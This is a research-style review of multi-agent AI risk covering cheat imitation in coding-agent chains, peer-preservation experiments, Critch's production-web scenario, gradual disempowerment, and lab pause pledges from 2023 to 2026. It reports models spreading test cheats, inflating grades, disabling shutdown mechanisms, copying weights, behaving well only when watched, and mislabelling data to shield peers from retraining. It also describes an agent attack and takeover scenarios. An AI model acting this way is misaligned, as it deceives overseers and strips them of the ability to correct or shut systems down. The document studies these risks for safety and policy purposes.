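Cheating can also continue after the model that started it has gone. Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents, each of which saw only submissions that had passed the tests. Suppose an agent sees *k* earlier submissions and copies a cheat with probability θ if exactly one of them contains it. Without a cheat to copy, it solves the task honestly with probability *u*. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing submissions by about

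*k*θ/*u*.

With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, this is about 0.56 on easy tasks, which agents solve 90% of the time, so cheating dies out. It is 1.25 on hard tasks, which they solve 40% of the time, so cheating spreads. The experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains and sometimes grew.

The evidence for imitation is therefore strong, but it comes from programming tasks with tests that agents could pass by cheating. Imitation also doesn't require a shared goal, since an agent that copies a cheat doesn't help the agent it copied.

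### Protecting other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested whether AI models would protect one another. They gave eight models from six developers ordinary office tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. For example, a model had to grade the other model's work, or clear files from a server that held the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a model). They never instructed the models to protect each other.

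All eight models sometimes did so anyway. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights to another server, or behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching. When Gemini 3 Flash had worked well with another model, it disabled that model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials, according to Kahn. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical. The prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal, so Google DeepMind's criticism of the earlier experiments doesn't apply.

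The presence of another model also made some models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when another model was present, compared with 1% when none was.

These results are weak evidence that rival companies' systems would protect each other. The tested models came from different developers, but Potter and colleagues describe the model under threat only as a "peer". *When AI Models Form Alliances*, a blog post by the software company Cierra, names one such peer as "Gemini Agent 2", which suggests that a Gemini model was protecting another Gemini. The peer also did nothing in return, and the tested model learned about their past dealings from a written record.

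It is also unclear why the models behave this way. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that Potter and colleagues define the behaviour by its results and don't claim that the models have social motives. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that makes a model too reluctant to cause harm.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) repeated the main tests on five of the models. It confirmed that models protect their peers and generally do so more after a good working relationship. The size of the effect was less reliable, and rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job, and found no significant difference across four models in how much they protected people and AI.

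This makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation, since a model that would also save a human colleague isn't siding with AI against people. But the model is still disobeying its instructions, and it might wrongly pass a rival's unsafe model for the same reason.

In experiments by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models often gave false labels that would protect another Claude model's refusals from retraining, while models from other developers rarely did. But every refusal came from Claude, so the experiments didn't test whether Claude would do the same for a rival's model.

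None of the experiments described here shows models from rival developers cooperating against people. Outside such experiments, hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together against human wishes when they attacked Hugging Face, but those agents all came from one developer.

A direct test would give models from two competing developers a long task in which each could report the other's misconduct, but both would do better if neither did. Researchers could vary whether each model knew who had built the other, and whether the other could reciprocate by staying silent. If the models stayed silent more often when they could expect silence in return, it would be evidence of cooperation. Such cooperation might develop without any messages between the models, as it did among pricing algorithms. If they stayed silent equally often in every case, a shared reluctance to report anyone would be the simpler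 explanation.

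## The production web: losing control while each system serves its owner

People could lose control even if AI systems never protected each other or disobeyed anyone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch describes companies that automate one decision after another because their competitors do, until much of the economy runs without people and nobody can stop it. He calls the resulting network of companies the "production web". The competition is among all the firms that use AI, not just those that develop it, so the same result could occur even if a single developer sold the same software to every firm.

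### How the web forms

The story begins with a new algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Several technology companies use it to build management assistants that analyze a firm's cash flow, work and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry, and some firms even replace their chief executives with it.

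The most automated firms also negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade heavily with each other. Between them, they supply materials, construct buildings, provide electricity and use robots to make almost anything, so the web can meet all its own needs without outside companies. One firm then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

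The usual checks on companies fail one by one. Banks are too slow for the automated firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the payment records they relied on. Courts ask whether consumers are worse off, but consumers are getting plentiful goods at very low prices. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

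People lose control long before the end of this story, when they can no longer do without the firms. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described that point on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the system as a whole is powerful enough to stop them from taking it back.

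### When replacing a company changes nothing

A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same outcome no matter which participants carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group keeps going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

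Critch retells the production web with different details to show that it has the same property.

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Engineering first | Firms automate programming before management |
| Banks adapt | Banks automate too and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow faster |
| Months instead of years | Automated trading organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days and start covering the Earth with factories in the second year |

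People lose control in every version, and Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce. Any firm or country that slows down loses ground to one that doesn't, so closing or reforming one company wouldn't change the outcome. Critch still wants developers to align individual systems, but he also wants to reduce the pressure. He counts the race in which companies cut safety to arrive first as another process that would continue without any one company. Some such processes could be beneficial, such as a market in which firms compete to provide good regulation.

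The story explains the concept, but it isn't evidence that real economies behave this way. One reader who considered the essay among the most important on AI risk still objected that Critch assumes too much efficiency. Large companies can survive for a long time without making the most efficient choice, and customers may turn against companies that do.

### Different explanations of the same outcome

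Christiano had told a similar story in *What failure looks like* (2019), but with a different cause. In the first part, AI makes people much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating customers. People correct these measures until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

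In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence. They are hard to weed out because behaving well in training is a good way to gain influence. They remain useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people can't recover from the failure. Control could also end more quietly: military leaders might issue an order and nothing would happen.

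Christiano attributes both parts to a failure to make AI do what people intend, so the systems in his story are misaligned. Competition makes the problem worse, since countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. But he thinks the basic problems could also arise inside one laboratory if progress were fast enough.

In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues trace the loss of control to a cause outside the AI systems. They argue that economies and governments have looked after people partly because they needed people's work, so a government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them. Even a critical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, praises the paper's point that this dependence has also limited culture, because a culture that left people unable to work would have undermined itself. AI would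 remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that the loss of human influence could be permanent and end in extinction.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues more generally that competition among varied AI systems works like natural selection, and that the systems that spread may be those that replace people, deceive them and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on this argument, calls behaviour selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense. By that definition, an AI is selfish if it helps engineers build more intelligent systems that people understand less well, even if the engineers asked it to. However, developers and customers do much of the selecting, so how far selection favours harmful traits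 depends on whether they can detect those traits and have a reason to avoid them.

| Account | Main cause | Are the systems misaligned? | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Pressure to produce | Increasingly | Drives every step |
| Christiano | AI that pursues measurable goals or influence | Yes | Makes the problem worse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | Not necessarily | Pushes institutions to replace people |
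| Hendrycks | Selection of the systems that spread best | Often, as selection proceeds | Does the selecting |

### The aligned-firm objection

Christiano made the main objection to the production web in reply to Critch. A firm run by an aligned AI could automate completely, trade with the other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any of them, while still using the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. So even if competition explains why firms produce so much, it can't explain why people stop benefiting from what they produce.

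Critch's text supports part of this objection. The automated companies in his story appear to maximise production, but their true objectives are whatever training happened to leave in their software. Christiano and others called this ordinary misalignment, and Critch was willing to use that word, though he would have said "imperfectly aligned". The story as written is therefore not a clear example of people losing control while every system does what its owner wants.

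Critch replied that the owners would let alignment weaken. At first, the automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. The board then finds that these meetings make the company uncompetitive and tells the AI to act without them, even if it warns that the results will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but none can stop alone without becoming uncompetitive. They also fail to agree on a common rule, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Critch also expects companies to deploy systems that are reliable enough to benefit their own stakeholders, a lower standard than being safe for everyone else.

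Christiano was not persuaded, because he considers an AI that drifts away from its owners' wishes unless they check it every day a central example of misalignment. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and small imperfections can add up. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 10,000 right decisions in a row. But a few wrong decisions do little damage if the owners can reverse them, so Critch's argument holds only if errors accumulate or become permanent.

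They also disagreed about how much a firm loses by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy where people save 99% of their income on average, but one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share falls by only about 31%. Such a very slow decline leaves plenty of resources for human needs.

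Critch is worried about a different disadvantage, the time firms spend on human supervision. If supervision halved a firm's growth rate, the firm would grow only 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and its share would fall by 99%. An AI that owners could safely leave unsupervised would remove this disadvantage. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can make such an AI before firms stop supervising the ones they have.

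Critch also argued that automated firms might cooperate on simple goals, such as producing more, but not on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Christiano asked why firms would cooperate to produce more, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese rival would lose out to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less. But if firms can make that deal, they should also be able to make one that protects something all their owners need.

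In the same exchange, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. These are personal judgements, and he said both had fallen considerably over the previous three years.

### Two automated firms and one water supply

A small example can test both of Critch's explanations: costs that fall on outsiders and weak bargaining among owners. Two automated factories and a town draw water from the same underground reserves. Each factory can take its usual amount or pump extra. Pumping extra earns a factory's owners 4 and does 10 of damage to the town's water. Both factories have AI managers perfectly aligned with their owners.

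If the owners live elsewhere and bear none of the damage, both factories pump extra. Each set of owners gains 4 and the town loses 20. The managers have done what their owners wanted, so aligned firms can cause serious harm. But a single owner of both factories would make the same choice, so competition did not cause the harm.

Now suppose the owners live in the town, and each factory's owners bear 30% of all the damage. Extra pumping at one factory then costs each set of owners 3. The table shows what the owners gain or lose, with A's owners listed first.

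| | B holds back | B pumps extra |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A pumps extra** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both factories pump extra. Each set of owners loses 2, and other residents lose 8. A single owner of both factories would not pump extra, because it would earn 4 from each factory's extra pumping but bear 6 of the damage. The harm in this case therefore comes from having separate firms.

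Christiano would expect the managers to point this out. A deal in which both hold back is worth 2 to each set of owners, and a fine of more than 1 for extra pumping would enforce it. Weak bargaining therefore explains the harm only if something prevents the deal. The owners might be unable to check each other's pumps, or the law might forbid competitors from jointly limiting production. With hundreds of factories instead of two, some owners might refuse to join and let the others hold back.

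But better bargaining doesn't always help. If extra pumping earns 7 instead of 4, each set of owners gains 7 − 6 = 1 when both factories pump, so they have no reason to make a deal. The other residents still lose 8, and the total damage of 20 exceeds the total earnings of 14. Protecting the residents would require a government limit on pumping or giving them a say in the deal. A single owner wouldn't protect them either, because it would also earn 7 and bear only 6 of the damage.

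The town keeps control as long as it can still close the factories, but would lose it if the town could not survive without them or if they gained power over its government. In one version of Critch's story, people ask governments to shut the web down, but governments find they could do so only through civil war.

Another participant in the exchange thought governments would act much earlier. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for more than half of the world economy, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and aligned AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch was less confident that American and Chinese institutions would avoid competing over how much control to give up.

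### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, extends Christiano's objection from companies to the whole economy. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own companies, data centres and land. All income would go to those owners unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax. People with money would still decide which films, news and ideas found an audience. The notes therefore argue that aligned AI would probably leave a small group of people with extreme power. Their rough guess is that everyone losing power despite alignment is ten times less likely than either this outcome or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

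Most people would have lost control in either case, but if a few owners could still correct their systems, the outcome would be closer to oligarchy. The distinction may mean little to someone without power, but it affects the remedy, because making AI more obedient would strengthen the owners without helping anyone else.

Another question in the notes is why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they lost power themselves, when they would have truthful AI advisers, strong reasons to listen and few others to negotiate with. Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues answer that leaders have less freedom than this suggests, because a president or chief executive who ignores the institution's interests may not stay in office. They also point to climate change, where clear scientific warnings have not produced enough coordinated action.

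One defender illustrates the problem by imagining two teams of people and AI systems. The first asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the second asks for the same thing but insists that people remain in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the first wins and its people lose control. The conclusion is much weaker if keeping people in charge barely reduces a team's power, or if a slightly weaker team can survive. Christiano's savings calculation suggests that small disadvantages take a very long time to matter, at least where property rights are secure and nobody goes to war.

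*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises doubts about the scenario but also constructs a version that its author found more convincing than expected. In this version, there are about 20 frontier companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms adapt their models for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully truthful. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks, so companies invest less in honesty. Some people still choose truthful AI and invest carefully, but they start fewer AI companies and their influence shrinks. This version requires moderate misalignment to last for years, even though millions of AI systems would be working on alignment throughout.

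In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI, and different countries may take different paths. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

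This is a fair objection to any account in which society declines without resistance. It applies less to Christiano, who expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will be poorly directed, or to Critch, in whose scenario governments try to regulate and fail. Resistance is also most likely to succeed early, while companies still need workers, but people would first have to notice a problem, and they might not while goods are cheap and plentiful.

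*The Veto Variable* (September 2026) questions whether this kind of loss of control requires competition. It argues that a single AI system with no rivals and no misaligned final goal could leave people in charge only in name. People's power to overrule the system hinders it whatever its goal, so even a system that has to protect their welfare may do best by weakening that power. Christiano would probably call such a system misaligned, since its owners wanted to keep their veto. But if the argument is right, having a single developer would not rule out this kind of loss of control.

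### Evidence on why firms automate

Critch's scenario depends on firms no longer requiring human approval for decisions because their rivals have stopped requiring it. A firm might also automate a decision because software is cheaper or better. A monopolist would have the same reason, so widespread automation is not enough to support the scenario.

The studies of pricing algorithms come closest to testing this, but they don't separate the two motives. Assad and co-authors measured the software's effect on petrol stations' margins, not whether stations adopted it because their neighbours had. In an experiment, people who let an algorithm set their prices often overrode it, so people who delegate a decision don't always give up control of it.

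A better test would compare firms whose closest rivals had stopped requiring human approval for a type of decision with similar firms whose rivals still required it. If Critch is right, the first group would drop the requirement sooner, and firms that kept it would lose business. Researchers could also look at what happens after the software makes an expensive mistake. If firms restore human approval and keep their customers, competitive pressure is weaker than Critch assumes. If they want to restore it but can't without losing business, the first part of his scenario is already happening.

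## Company pledges to stop or slow down, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024 the leading AI companies promised to stop if their own systems became too dangerous. By 2026 they more often promised to slow down if their rivals did too.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, made the first prominent call for a joint pause. It asked every laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

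### The first safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI promised not to release a model still rated above medium with safeguards in place, and not to develop a model further if it was rated critical. Google DeepMind was more tentative in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024. If a model came close to a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, Google would put work on hold or take other precautions.

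Also in May 2024, 16 companies, including these three as well as Meta and xAI, jointly promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. Each company would set its own.

### Clauses about rivals

Later versions of the policies took account of what other companies did.

| Policy | What the company said about rivals |
|---|---|
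| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopted its safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals did, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do |

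OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic argued in 2024 that if another developer had already created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. In 2026 it argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

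The argument about small contributions applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. Once one company's model will explain how to make a biological weapon, a second model that does so adds little risk. But a second misaligned system can escape control even if the first does not. If each system without proper safeguards has an independent 10% chance of escaping, a company that drops its safeguards in response to a reckless competitor raises the risk that at least one system escapes from 10% to 19%.

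If every company had only a clause of this kind and followed it, none would lower its safeguards first. The danger comes from a company that has promised nothing, or that misjudges its own system, because all the others may then follow it. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but OpenAI could keep that promise while being only slightly more careful than its most reckless rival.

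OpenAI retained a pledge to pause development at the "critical" level of danger, its highest, until it has better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have reached this level. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. Such a pledge is hard to enforce when the company that made it also decides whether its conditions have been met.

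### From Davos to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said he would prefer a slower pace, but he thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He argued that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work it out.

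In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier did so in a way that it could verify. According to Felstead, Anthropic wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Some researchers were unimpressed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who accused the big companies of joining a "hype train" about AI that improves itself.

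The campaign grew after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed it. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

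The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

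In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet.

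He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about how dangerous AI would behave. He now thinks an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts with access like an employee's would check whether a company kept its safety promises.
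- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first, which does not slow anything down but would let rivals check whether a company had slowed. Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

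On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
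4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted no limit on speed, and in Li Gan's model of three racing companies, such audits do little to slow the race. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Although he is the leading advocate of slowing down, he too described AI as a contest, saying at the signing that "we can win safely" (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

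### Five principles for a law

In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The table compares them with the accord, using Parekh's summary of the details.

| | Accord, September | Amodei's proposed law, November |
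|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Internal monitoring | Required whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use |
| **Outside testing** | An auditor checks the company's controls | Government or licensed testers can block both release and internal training |
| **AI that improves AI** | No limit | A waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one |
| **Overall pace** | No limit | No training or deployment past set capability levels without matching gains in safety |
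| **Enforcement** | Voluntary | Binding |

Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. If a company trained a much better model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep each model from helping with research until its successor was ready, so AI research would always rely on models one generation behind the best. The wait would matter less if most of a company's progress came from improvements too small to count as significant advances.

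### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that all developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to pass a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone.

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then

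log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*).

Lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% scores 0.69. OpenAI's score was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, which correspond to a typical probability of about 50%.

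Different companies' scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score. Suppose two models predict the same program equally well, and each has a total of 760, which is divided by the number of tokens to give its score. A model whose company splits the program into 1,000 tokens scores 0.76, while one whose company splits it into 1,200 scores 0.63 and appears to have passed Pachocki's window, although it is no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the scores would still be hard to compare because each company tests its models on its own private code.

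Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a deeper objection on 4 December. Perplexity measures *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If developers limited only that stage, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same score, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index rates them at 127 and 142.5. The difference comes from training done after pretraining, which the limit would not cover.

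Kaplan suggested relying on evaluators inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a 30 November essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named an outside body to verify compliance.

The exchange did produce some openness. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores showed competitors more clearly where it stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve less than two weeks later.

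### What the companies gave up

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported steps that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that it was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

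Anthropic also took three smaller or more temporary steps. It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. And it paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved.

OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. Altman and Brockman said this came "at a real competitive cost". Altman had also said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes, however, that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

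In Gan's model, a six-week delay by one of three racing companies would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%, and the same delay by all three would lower it to about 72%. These figures assume that the whole takeoff ends six weeks later. If a company keeps improving its existing models while it waits, the delay is shorter and lowers the risk by less.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström made a similar calculation about the 14-day wait. If Anthropic loses control after six more generations of models, the waits will have added up to a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. Six is a guess, but the delay would be short for any plausible number of generations.

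Investors also didn't seem worried that Anthropic was sacrificing its position. Its shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though they may have risen for other reasons.

Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Anthropic introduced a new flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, three weeks before it announced its pause on releases. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

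These dates are weak evidence of whether the companies are slowing down, because a model released in November may have finished most of its training before the campaign began. If training was really delayed, there should be a gap in releases in early 2027. A company could also delay a model's release while using it internally to build the next one, so outsiders would need to see internal work as well.

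The record on regulation is also mixed. In September Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, to require outside audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on safeguards governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

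### The objection that China will not stop

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. American companies have the same fear, and Axios noted that Chinese models anyone can download were closing the gap.

Amodei accepts part of this. He opposes a complete halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he argues that the United States can slow down somewhat because it is ahead, and can protect its lead by restricting chip exports. He puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that. If a 90-day waiting period delayed every generation of American models in full and Chinese companies kept their pace, two generations would use up a six-month lead.

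Unilateral American restraint can therefore last only a short time unless export controls slow China too or the two countries reach an agreement. The signatories of the July statement wanted an international effort for this reason, and some experts told Nolan that a deal could resemble nuclear arms control, with each side checking the other. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents, though the hotline doesn't let either country check whether the other has slowed down.

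Bessent's argument also assumes that the country that gets ahead will control what it builds. If the main danger is losing control, a rushed American system could harm Americans as much as a Chinese one. His objection is stronger against a halt that leaves China free to continue than against safety work that uses up part of a lead.

### The objection that incumbents gain

A company that is ahead may benefit from rules that make it hard for others to catch up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* urges caution when someone with as much money at stake as Amodei calls for strict regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. A limit on capabilities would tend to keep the leading companies ahead, and Anthropic would have to change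 little under rules that require what it already does.

Some details of the November proposal count against this explanation. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small ones. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. But a young company that reached the frontier would still face costs that older rivals could more easily afford.

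Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators applies whatever anyone's motives are. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose large fines. Evaluators who work beside equally skilled Anthropic staff for a fraction of the pay may hope for a job there. If Anthropic's backers pay them well, they are no longer independent. Amodei's later proposal to make evaluators compulsory would give them legal backing, but it leaves open who would pay them.

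### The objection that antitrust law forbids it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the "rule of reason". But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. These include agreements among competitors to limit output, and a joint pause looks very much like one.

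Arguing that a pause is necessary for safety might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But the companies' lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state lawsuits outside the federal government's control.

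The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead draws on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Practical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
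| Each company has a contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | High, possibly illegal per se | A court could strike it down |

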